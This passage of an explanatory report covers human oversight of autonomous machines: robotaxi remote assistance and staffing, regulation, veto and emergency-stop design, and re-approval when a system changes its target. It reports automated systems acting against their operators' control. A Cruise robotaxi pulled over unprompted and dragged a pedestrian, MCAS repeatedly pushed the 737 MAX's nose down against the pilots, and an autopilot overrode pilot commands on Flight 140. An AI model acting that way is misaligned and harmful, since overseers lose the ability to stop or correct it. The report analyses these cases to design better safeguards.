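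Someone also has to decide whether the fleet should operate at all while a fault persists. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and the district says the company refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that none of the incidents had caused a collision and that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The safety engineer Phil Koopman disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, putting their rate of violations at perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Neither claim is conclusive, because Waymo published no comparison with its statement and Koopman's figure is a rough estimate. But Koopman is right that the company had milder options than a shutdown, such as putting safety drivers in the cars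 or avoiding the places where bus-tracking software showed children boarding.

### Moving after a collision

Asking for help would have been safer than moving after a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped after hitting her, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over to clear the road and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, and the car could do it without anyone's permission. Cruise later changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one.

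The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, by contrast, stayed in its lane until the agent had called 911. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that the car was travelling at 17 mph when the nine-year-old ran out between two vehicles. It braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She got up and walked to the kerb. After the 911 call, the car followed the agent's directions to move out of the lane.

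This is a good order of events, but Waymo may not have designed the car to follow it every time. According to Waymo's letter, an alert about a collision should reach an agent in about a tenth of a second, and the ADS should pull over with or without the agent's confirmation. If "pull over" includes driving to the kerb, the car could repeat Cruise's mistake. A car should be free to stop after hitting a person but should need an agent's consent before it moves again. Moving could do irreversible harm to someone underneath, while staying still usually gives the agent time to look. If traffic might hit the stopped car, the agent has to weigh that danger too, and cameras that cannot see under the car may not show enough to decide.

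### How many cars one assistant can serve

Waymo has disclosed enough to estimate the maximum help its agents could give. In February 2026, it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The vehicles drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

There was therefore one agent for every 43 vehicles. A week has 604,800 seconds, so 70 agents provide about 42.3 million seconds of work, or 10.6 seconds for each mile the fleet drives. If agents spent half their time answering requests, they would have 5.3 seconds per mile, enough for one 30-second request every 5.7 miles.

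This is an upper limit on how often the cars ask for help, and the real number could be far lower. The 50% and the 30 seconds are assumptions, and the 70 agents include specialists who spend some of their time dealing with collisions, the police and towing. The limit does rule out agents secretly driving the cars, since 10.6 seconds per mile is much less than the two minutes it takes to drive a mile at 30 mph.

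In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a formula for the number of robots that one person can operate, which they called fan-out:

**fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time**

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot. If each request takes 30 seconds, one person can serve 43 cars only if each car goes at least 21 minutes without needing help. If the person should be busy only half the time, each car can request help about once every 43 minutes. These times include the hours when cars are parked, so a car in traffic can request help more often.

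The formula assumes that requests never overlap. When two cars request help from the same operator at once, one has to wait, so adding waiting times to the drone model lowered its predictions of how many aircraft one operator could handle. Waymo reduces the problem by sending requests to a shared pool of agents. If each agent were responsible for 43 particular cars, two cars could be waiting for one agent while another agent was idle.

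Shared staffing does not prevent fatigue. Aurora's letter describes 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time, and its software reassigns their requests. But Waymo also measures agents' speed and accuracy and immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake, so agents may feel pressure to answer quickly even when the image is unclear. An "I can't tell" button that keeps the car stopped and passes the question to a colleague would give them another choice, provided managers do not count its use as a slow answer.

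### When many cars ask at once

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, unlike in Austin, the answers to robotaxis' requests for help came late. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes how the robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. Waymo acknowledged a backlog of requests.

The total work does not seem large enough to explain the backlog. Even if each of the cars' roughly 7,000 crossings of dark signals had needed a 30-second answer, the requests would have taken about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could have done in 50 minutes. This estimate leaves out requests from cars that never got across, and Waymo may have had a different number of agents in December. Still, it is more likely that too many requests arrived at the same time or that each took longer than usual.

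Requests can queue up quickly during a power cut. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer at most 140 a minute. The cars normally send 70 requests a minute, but a power cut raises this to 200. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait more than four minutes. If each answer takes a minute because the agents have to study an unfamiliar junction, they can handle only 70 a minute. After ten minutes, the queue is then 1,300 requests long and the wait is almost 19 minutes.

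The cars also make the problem worse for each other. A car waiting at a junction for an answer blocks the cars behind it, and any robotaxis among them may then ask for help getting past it. Pulling over is sensible when one car loses its connection, but if hundreds do it in the same district, they can fill the streets that fire engines need.

Hiring more staff is an expensive way to prepare for a rare event. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers, brings in more assistants or transfers requests to another centre. After the power cut, Waymo chose to let its cars proceed more decisively at dark signals. This removes many requests, but no person checks the crossings at a time when traffic is least predictable. A company could instead let an agent approve a rule for a whole district, such as treating every dark signal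 as a four-way stop, and keep individual requests for junctions where a car detects something else unusual. A mistaken approval would affect many cars, so a second person should confirm each rule.

### Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

Markey's main complaint is that none of the seven companies disclosed how often its assistants intervene. He argues that frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy. Waymo replied that the number of requests is "not material" because its cars resolve most of them alone, and that publishing it would reveal trade secrets. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because companies count requests differently.

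Waymo is right that the raw number of requests is a poor measure, because a cautious car may send many requests but need little help. A better measure is how often an assistant's answer changed what the car did, which Markey also asked for. Waymo claims in its letter that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but gives no figures. Only Motional gave figures for a related trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around parked vehicles and similar obstructions, but the percentages do not show whether the total number of requests fell.

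Markey also objects that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex tasks to a team in the United States. A licence is weak evidence of competence at this job because driving tests don't involve assessing a scene through a remote car's cameras. The Austin agent worked in Michigan and still gave the wrong answer. A test that uses recorded requests, which Waymo says is already part of its training, resembles the job more closely than a driving test does.

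A car that can stop safely without help does not depend on an assistant to avoid a crash. The senator's report is therefore less convincing when it argues that a car must depend on timely help to get through a dangerous situation if it pulls over when it loses its connection to an assistant. The companies also go too far when they reply that their cars can reach a safe state alone and need people only to continue the trip, because a stopped car can still be a hazard or an obstruction, as the power cut showed.

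Waymo also cites an independent audit from 2025, in which the testing company TÜV SÜD visited one of its centres for several days and confirmed that its practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The audit examined training and procedures, and checked that agents were not driving the vehicles. As Waymo describes it, the audit did not measure how often agents' answers were wrong.

Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance. He accepted that assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and might be an important backup, a more moderate position than his report's language suggests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he was also preparing legislation.

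### Rules on remote operators

The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance, but Zoox must meet training and reporting requirements under the exemption NHTSA granted for its unconventional vehicle. The exemption expressly permits remote guidance. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles, but it creates no new binding duties.

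In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released rules that distinguish remote drivers, who perform the driving task, from remote assistants. Both must meet qualification and training standards (FreightWaves, *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*). Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes (Land Line, *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). Some of the rules applied immediately, and others take effect in stages.

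The 30-second rule affects staffing as well as communication. During a power cut, police and firefighters call at the same time as cars request help, so a company that uses the same people for both could miss the deadline. It needs either separate staff or a queue that puts first responders ahead of the cars.

California's governor signed another law, Senate Bill 1246, on September 30, 2026. EIN Presswire's *Senator Dave Cortese’s SB 1246 Strengthening Oversight and Public Safety Standards* describes an earlier version that would have required both remote drivers and assistants to work in the United States and hold California licences, and would have set staffing standards. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists location and licensing requirements for remote drivers among the signed law's main provisions, but does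 not mention assistants or staffing ratios there. If the final text does not cover assistants, Waymo can keep using agents in the Philippines, because they only give advice.

The new law also requires companies to have local technicians who can go to a vehicle in person, and to notify local governments when a whole fleet fails. Companies face fines if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Most of the requirements take effect on July 1, 2028.

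Texas regulates driverless vehicle companies and their vehicles more than the people in their remote centres. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get state authorisation before running a commercial service without a human driver. They must certify, among other things, that their vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. The state can suspend or revoke the authorisation.

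UN Regulation 157 deals with a person in the driver's seat, so it offers little guidance on remote assistants. An amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, in force since July 2022, lets an automated driving system satisfy the treaty's requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver. The system must comply with the technical rules and domestic law of the country where it operates, so each country decides who may assist a vehicle remotely and how many vehicles that person may serve.

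California's regulators can also restrict where a fleet drives. On November 17, 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo had recalled its software earlier in the year over freeway construction zones. The remedy included better recognition of the zones, lower speeds and more scope for remote assistance if a car entered one (NHTSA, 2026). The car must slow down for the assistance to be useful, because at 65 mph it travels about 290 metres during a ten-second exchange and may be well inside the construction zone before the agent replies.

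## Building a veto over actions that can kill

A robotaxi can reject a human assistant's suggestion if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But a veto over a dangerous action must let a person stop the machine even when its software detects nothing wrong.

Engineers can build a veto in five main ways: approval before an irreversible step, a timed veto, an abort window, an enabling switch that a person has to hold, and an emergency stop. The table compares what happens when the supervisor does nothing, the link fails or the machine loses power. "Should" marks behaviour the designer has to add.

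| Mechanism | Supervisor does nothing | Link fails | Power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an irreversible step | The step does not happen | The step does not happen | The machine should ask again when it restarts |
| Timed veto | The action goes ahead | The machine should cancel the countdown | The machine should announce the action again when it restarts |
| Abort window | The action runs to its end | The machine should stop or back out if it still can | The action may continue if it needs no power, as a falling load does |
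| Enabling switch | The machine stops when the person lets go | The machine should stop | The motors stop, and brakes should hold the load |
| Emergency stop | The machine keeps running | The machine should stop | The motors stop, and brakes should hold the load |

### Approval, timed veto and abort window

Suppose a demolition robot has to cut a pipe that may still contain gas. It drives to the pipe, rests its blade on the pipe and cuts. The best place for an approval is just before the cut, because everything up to then is reversible and the supervisor can judge the pipe from the latest picture. An approval at the start of the job would take the supervisor just as long, but the scene could change before the cut.

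The approval should name one pipe, cover one cut and expire after a few seconds. If the robot loses power after receiving approval, it should ask again when it restarts, since a worker may have walked up in the meantime.

During a timed veto, the robot can't tell whether a silent supervisor agrees or has a frozen screen, so the countdown should run only while the supervisor's console keeps confirming that it is displaying the announcement. This protects against a lost connection but doesn't detect that the supervisor has left the console. A "seen" button would help with that, though pressing it takes almost as much attention as giving consent.

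Airline pilots have an abort window on every take-off. They can abandon the take-off until the aircraft reaches a speed they calculated beforehand. Above that speed there may not be enough runway left to stop, so they normally continue even if an engine fails. The window works well because the crew knows exactly when it closes.

A designer can give the supervisor more time to abort by having the machine do the reversible part of the action first, and slowly. If the robot's blade spends 8 seconds scoring the outside of the pipe before it breaks through, the supervisor has 8 seconds to abort. The screen should show when that time runs out, because a supervisor who sees the abort button still lit may think it can still prevent the breakthrough.

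### How long a timed veto should last

Assume that a supervisor's response times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick and a few take much longer. Let the median be 6 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. Both figures are made up for this example. The share of intended vetoes that arrive within a window of *w* seconds is then

**share in time = Φ(ln(w / 6) / 0.5)**

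where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 10-second window, ln(10 / 6) is 0.51, dividing by 0.5 gives 1.02, and Φ(1.02) is about 0.85.

The table applies this to 1,000 announced actions, of which the supervisor wants to veto 20. The waiting time is calculated as if every action waits for the full window.

| Window | Vetoes in time | Unwanted actions that go ahead | Total waiting | Extra waiting for each additional action stopped |
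|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 36% | 13 | 83 minutes | – |
| 10 s | 85% | 3 | 167 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 20 s | 99% | 0.2 | 333 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 30 s | 99.9% | 0.01 | 500 minutes | 19 hours |

Whether the extra waiting is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Let *q* be the chance that the supervisor would want to veto the action, *H* the harm if the action wrongly goes ahead, and *c* the harm done by one more second of delay. Let *f(w)* be the chance per second that an intended veto arrives at time *w*. In this example, once the window is at least 5 seconds long, a longer one is worthwhile as long as

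**q × f(w) × H > c**

At 10 seconds *f(w)* is 0.047, and at 20 seconds it is 0.0022. With *q* at 2%, extending a 10-second window makes sense if each second of delay does less than about 1/1,000 of the harm of a wrong action. For a 20-second window, the threshold is about 1/23,000. Delaying a parcel delivery easily meets both thresholds when the wrong action would kill someone. Delaying a robot that closes a valve to stop a toxic leak might meet neither, because people are breathing the gas while it waits.

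The calculation overstates how many bad actions the supervisor would stop. It counts only vetoes he intends to make, so if he overlooks a fifth of the bad actions, he can stop at most 80% of them, however long the window. If the command takes a second to arrive and take effect, a 10-second window leaves him 9 seconds to respond, and 79% of intended vetoes succeed instead of 85%. If he is watching several machines and his median response time doubles to 12 seconds, only 36% succeed within a 10-second window.

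Requiring consent might even be faster, and nothing would go ahead without an answer. If approving takes as long as vetoing, the average wait is 6.8 seconds. But the supervisor has to give 1,000 answers instead of 20, and after hundreds of sound proposals he may approve the next one without checking it.

### Enabling switches

A person who programs an industrial robot often stands within its reach. Programmers move the arm with a portable controller called a teach pendant and can be injured if they activate the wrong function, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

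An enabling switch protects the programmer. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers, explains that the robot can move only while the person holds the switch in a particular position. Pressing the switch must not be enough to start movement, which requires a separate control. Older switches have two positions, so a robot keeps moving if a frightened person clenches his hand. Robots built since February 2007 need three-position switches, which stop the robot if the person lets go or squeezes hard.

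With a hold-to-run control, by contrast, the same button moves the machine when held and stops it when released. Both arrangements stop the machine when the person's input ends, for example because they faint or drop the control. But holding a switch, like holding a steering wheel, does not prove that a person is paying attention.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2026) requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The designer has to choose that time carefully. With a half-second limit, a machine travelling at 2 metres per second covers up to a metre after losing the signal before it starts to brake. A much shorter limit could stop the machine at every brief radio dropout.

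### Emergency stops

An emergency stop works only if somebody presses it, so the Machinery Regulation requires it to back up other protective measures, not replace them. The button must be easy to see and reach, and must work in every operating mode. Once pressed, it must keep the stop command in force until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it must only allow a restart, not trigger one. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, sets out much the same principles, including that the emergency stop takes priority over the machine's other functions.

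IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them from the European version:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors or other actuators immediately, so the stop is uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine makes a controlled stop, then cuts it.
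- Category 2 makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, only stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable for stopping a machine in case of danger. After a category 2 stop, a controller error could set the motors moving again.

Category 0 depends least on the control system, but it isn't always the safest choice, because a fast-moving arm may coast or swing and a gripper that needs power may drop what it is holding. Category 1 lets the motors slow the arm along a planned path, which is safer as long as the controller still works. If the controller might be the source of the danger, a designer can set a short time limit on the controlled stop, after which a separate circuit cuts the power regardless.

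### How far away a person has to be

A machine that detects people by itself still needs time to stop. The current edition of ISO 13855, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers the minimum distance between a safeguard and the danger zone, so that nobody can reach the danger before it ends. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

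**S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z**

*K* is the speed at which a person approaches, set at 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a moving arm or hand. *T* is the time from detection until the machine is safe. *D<sub>DS</sub>* allows for how far someone can reach through or past the safeguard before it reacts, and *Z* covers other factors such as measurement error.

Take a robot arm behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when somebody breaks one. Assume that the curtain and control system respond in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in 0.4, and a tolerance adds 0.05, so *T* is 0.55 seconds. Assume 120 millimetres for *D<sub>DS</sub>* and 50 for *Z*. At 2,000 millimetres per second, the distance comes to 1,270 millimetres. Because this is more than 500, the designer may use the walking speed instead:

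**S = (1,600 × 0.55) + 120 + 50 = 1,050 mm**

The curtain must stand at least 1.05 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach. If worn brakes add 0.2 seconds to the stopping time, the required distance grows by 320 millimetres, so a curtain that was far enough away when installed may later be too close.

An emergency stop is only a backup because a colleague has to notice the intruder and press the button. With the median response of 6 seconds assumed earlier, the intruder would walk another 9.6 metres before the button was pressed. The required distance would be almost 11 metres, and half of all responses would still come too late.

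The 2024 edition adds a calculation for hazards that move. Suppose the arm is on a mobile base, which carries its own sensors and travels at 1 metre per second. If the base does not accelerate after detecting a person, the extra distance is

**S<sub>M</sub> = (v<sub>0</sub> × T) − (d / 2) × t<sub>m</sub>²**

where *v<sub>0</sub>* is its speed, *d* its deceleration and *t<sub>m</sub>* its braking time. Braking at 2,500 millimetres per second squared takes 0.4 seconds, so *S<sub>M</sub>* is 550 − 200, or 350 millimetres. The total distance rises to 1.4 metres. At 2 metres per second, the braking time doubles and the required distance is about 2.8 metres. A mobile robot whose sensors see only 1.4 metres ahead must therefore keep to the lower speed.

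The ISO standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall, or anyone under 14. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 2.2 metres before the fixed arm stopped, more than twice the distance in the example. These limits may be acceptable in a factory but not for a robot on a pavement, where small children run about.

A light curtain may also fail to detect a person who has walked through it and is standing next to the robot. If that is possible, ISO 13855 requires additional measures to prevent a restart while somebody is inside the guarded area. Unless other sensors detect people there, the restart button has to be out of reach from inside.

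### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting a machine's power can cause an accident. OSHA gives the example of a hydraulic arm that drops on a worker because a leaking line has lost pressure. The Machinery Regulation requires that no moving part or held object fall when the power or network fails. A robot arm that lifts heavy sheets could meet this requirement with brakes that close when they lose power and a gripper that stays shut without power.

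Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. A truck should not stop on a railway crossing, a drone would fall if it stopped its motors in mid-air, and a surgical robot may be pressing on a bleeding vessel. In each case the supervisor needs one command that stops movement and another that brings the machine to safety, such as by clearing the crossing, landing or holding the instrument still.

The right default can therefore change during a single task. If the truck loses its link before it enters the crossing, it should wait, but once its front wheels are on the rails, it should continue to the other side if the way is clear. The designer has to decide, for each stage of the task, what the machine does if the supervisor does not respond, the link fails or the power fails.

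The Machinery Regulation allows for these problems. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and may trigger protective movements where necessary. For instance, a machine that has pulled in someone's hand might need to open its rollers. The regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where one would not reduce the risk.

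### Rules for the design

A stop should not depend on anything that may have caused the danger. If a robot's planning software has frozen, a stop message that this software has to process is useless, and so is a second button wired to the same computer. Where necessary for safety, the Machinery Regulation requires self-propelled machines to have an emergency brake with a fully independent control, in case the main brake fails.

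Many people may need the power to stop a machine, but only one should be able to start it or change what it does. Under the regulation, using one control position disables the others, except for their stop controls. Confusion over authority contributed to the crash of China Airlines Flight 140 in 1994. The autopilot was abandoning the landing while the pilots were trying to continue it, and their manual commands did not override it. The conflicting commands made the aircraft stall. The manufacturer later changed the autopilot so that pilots could override it manually.

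The supervisor also needs to see whether the veto has worked. The machine may never receive a stop command that the console has sent, so the screen should distinguish between "sent", "received" and "stopped", and "stopped" should come from a sensor that measures movement. The screen should also show clearly which machine the command affects. Otherwise, someone supervising twelve robots might stop the wrong one.

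### Temporary interventions

Sometimes a complete stop is more than the supervisor needs. Thomas Herrmann points out that people avoid emergency stops when restarting is slow and expensive. They may let a doubtful process continue or find a way around it. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), he proposes giving users smaller, temporary interventions after which the automation resumes. He ranks them by the mental effort they take, especially planning.

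| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process for a time or until the situation changes | Stops automatic parking until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes detailed control for a while | Drives past a construction site |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a threshold or a rule | Makes the car drive more slowly through a scenic landscape |
| 4 | Makes a temporary change to learn what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was necessary |
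| 5 | Changes the process for a future period | Reduces the watering of a garden for several days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes and allows for side effects | Delays household appliances until there is solar power |

Only a pause or a short takeover is likely to be quick enough when an action could kill someone within seconds. A supervisor could also change a rule in advance, for example by lowering a delivery robot's speed limit near a school. Supervisors should not experiment with a threshold during live operation when a wrong guess could kill someone.

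Herrmann illustrates a good temporary intervention with automatic emergency braking in trucks. A car that joins the motorway close in front of a truck can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it on again. He suggests a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which the system turns back on and signals that it is active. If drivers press the button at every junction, the manufacturer should change the system.

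The automatic return is sensible here because it restores a protection. But a timer should never restart a dangerous movement by itself, because a robot arm that resumed after 30 seconds could injure somebody still reaching into it. The machine can signal that it is ready, but a person should confirm that the danger has passed. Even when the return makes things safer, the machine should signal it beforehand, because a truck driver who believes the brakes are still suspended may not expect them to engage.

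Herrmann derived his levels from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, not from experiments. He has found isolated examples, such as heating systems with a party mode, but no complete interface of the kind he proposes. His ranking by effort is plausible, but nobody has shown that it predicts which interventions people manage under pressure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, although both had switches that could have disabled the system responsible, known as MCAS. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. It relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wing met the air, and when that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

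The pilots could temporarily counter MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns. But about five seconds after they released the switches, it could start again, with no announcement. To stop it for good, they had to turn off two cut-out switches between their seats.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash, so the crew had to recognise an unfamiliar fault while the control column shook and the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The switches worked, but a crew had to realise what to switch off before they could use them.

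The second crew knew more because Boeing and the US aviation regulator had issued warnings after the first crash, and they did use the cut-out switches. But the switches also disabled the electric trim, leaving them with a hand-operated wheel that is very hard to turn at high speed. They apparently restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A veto that stops the automation must also leave the person with a workable way to undo what the automation has done.

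The time budget was also unrealistic. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the safety assumptions gave pilots four seconds to respond, but one Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. It also trained pilots to deal with MCAS. The technical changes are the better safeguard because they make a crew less likely to need the veto.

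### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash into the ground is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

The system has to act without the pilot's approval, since the pilot may have fainted in a tight turn or lost track of where the ground is. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona.

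Pilots can still override the manoeuvre. This protects them if the map or the predicted path is wrong, but it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a rescue he needs. The system reduces this conflict by acting very late, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. If it acted earlier, fighter pilots who fly low on purpose might find it a nuisance and turn it off.

Both the F-16 system and MCAS move the controls without the pilot's approval. The F-16 system intervenes rarely and briefly, its pilots know about it, and it returns control when the danger is over. The faulty version of MCAS intervened repeatedly based on a single sensor, and the pilots killed in the first crash did not know it existed.

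### Surgical robots

A surgeon can approve a surgical robot's plan, correct the robot as it works, or do both. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University described in 2022, joined pieces of intestine in live pigs through keyhole surgery. It generated several plans for the stitches, and the operator chose one for it to carry out, so one approval covered many stitches.

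A surgeon needs less attention to approve a robot's whole suturing plan than to approve every stitch, but soft tissue moves, so the approved stitches may no longer be in the right places. The approval should therefore lapse if the tissue shifts further than the plan allows, and the robot should then propose a new plan.

A surgeon can correct SRT-H, a robot from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, by voice during an operation. In 2025 its developers reported that it had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without human help. One part of its software sends instructions in ordinary language to the part that moves the instruments, so a surgeon can also give it instructions, such as telling it to move its left arm. Herrmann places short commands of this kind at level 2.

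A spoken correction suits slow movements, such as positioning a gripper, but it is too slow to stop scissors that close in a fraction of a second. A robot that operates on patients should place the clips, show the surgeon where they are, and wait for the surgeon's consent before each cut. The gallbladders in the experiment came from dead animals and could not bleed, so the experiment could not test how safely the robot could pause during a haemorrhage.

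### The supervisory function in EU law

The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors or warehouse vehicles, to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This lets a person remotely receive information and alerts and give a few orders. The rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

The supervisory function must limit the supervisor to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. It must show completely and accurately what the machine is doing, and alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate when the function is off. The machine must also keep its own safety functions running while it follows the supervisor's orders, so an order to start does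 not switch off its obstacle detection.

Compared with ordinary monitoring, this arrangement requires less constant vigilance because the supervisor receives alerts, and the short list of orders limits the harm that a mistaken supervisor can do. However, a tractor could satisfy the regulation's wording with the function switched on and nobody at the desk to answer its alerts. A manufacturer could close this gap by making the tractor stop when an alert goes unanswered.

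The text also allows the supervisor to use the remote orders only when he can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a device, and when its protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting a machine, but it also covers stopping. Read literally, it means a supervisor whose camera fails may not use the remote stop, just when he can no longer tell whether anyone is in danger. The safest way to comply is to make the tractor stop by itself as soon as the camera or a protective device fails.

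The requirements will change again. An amendment from July 2026 obliges the European Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these must reflect the requirements of the EU's AI Act, including human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. A tractor designed for the 2027 rules may therefore need a different supervisory function a year and a half later.

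## Requiring approval when the system changes its target

The approval given to the demolition robot covered only one pipe because the person who gave it had judged only that pipe, perhaps from a drawing that showed it was empty. A change of target means switching to a different object, person, place or goal after authorisation. It requires a new decision because the earlier one was based on evidence about the original target.

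### What an approval covers

The location matters even when the object stays the same. A drone can safely lower a parcel onto an empty lawn, but lowering the same parcel onto a pavement could injure somebody. An army vehicle may be a lawful target in open desert but not beside a hospital, where an attack could kill too many patients.

The time matters because people move. Suppose a supervisor's picture shows nobody within 20 metres of a landing pad, and the drone is dangerous to anyone within 4 metres of the pad. Somebody just outside the picture, walking at 1.6 metres per second, could be in danger 10 seconds later. The approval should therefore expire after

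**t = (D − R) / v**

where *D* is the distance the supervisor can see to be clear, *R* is the radius of the danger and *v* is the speed at which a person might approach. For a child running at 4 metres per second, the approval lasts only 4 seconds. If the drone needs 15 seconds to descend, it has to send a new picture on the way down or keep checking for people itself and climb away if one comes near.

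### Building the check

The system must first record what the supervisor authorised: the object, its position, the period, the purpose and any conditions, such as the pad being empty. The record needs a description or picture of the target as well as its coordinates, because either could be wrong. In May 1999 a US Air Force bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. As Mary Cummings recounts in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates. The bomb was guided by GPS, so a check that only compared its course with the authorised coordinates would have missed the error.

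To detect a departure from the record, the system should compare each new plan with the original authorisation, not with the plan before it. Otherwise a drone with a tolerance of 2 metres could move its landing point 1 metre ten times and end up 10 metres away without requesting approval. Distance alone is also a poor measure, because a 2-metre shift might not matter in a field but could put the drone on the wrong side of a garden fence.

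If the tolerance is too tight, the supervisor gets so many requests that they may stop reading them. A supervisor can avoid this by approving a range of minor changes in advance. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) imagines a fighter pilot whose accompanying drones propose a new formation to deal with a threat. The pilot lets them make small manoeuvres on their own but keeps authority over lethal force.

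The software that checks for a change of target should use different evidence from the software that plans the route. Otherwise, if a drone mistakes the neighbour's patio for its landing pad, the check will repeat the mistake and detect no change.

When the system detects a change, the screen should show the old and new targets side by side with the reason for the change, so that the supervisor knows whether the old target is still available. If a drone proposes another site because it would save two minutes, the supervisor can refuse, but if the old site is blocked, refusing means the drone has to wait or go home.

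The system should require the supervisor's consent rather than offer a timed veto, because under a veto the supervisor's silence would authorise a target that nobody has examined. If the supervisor does not answer, the machine holds its position or returns. If the supervisor approves the new target, the old authorisation should end. Otherwise the machine will have two permitted targets and can switch between them without further approval.

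### A delivery drone that loses its landing site

A drone is carrying medicine to a marked pad behind a clinic, 4 kilometres from its base. It arrives to find a van parked on the pad. Its software proposes a school playing field 600 metres farther from the base, and the supervisor sees this comparison:

| | Authorised | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Pad behind the clinic | School playing field |
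| Picture | Live image, with the van outlined | Aerial photograph from last year |
| People nearby | None in view | Unknown |
| Last safety inspection | March | Never |
| Who collects the medicine | A nurse at the clinic | Nobody yet |
| Reason for the change | A van is on the pad | Nearest open ground on the map |

The drone cannot see the field yet, so the supervisor should not approve a landing there. He can approve a flight to the field, which is reversible, and decide about the landing when the drone sends a live picture.

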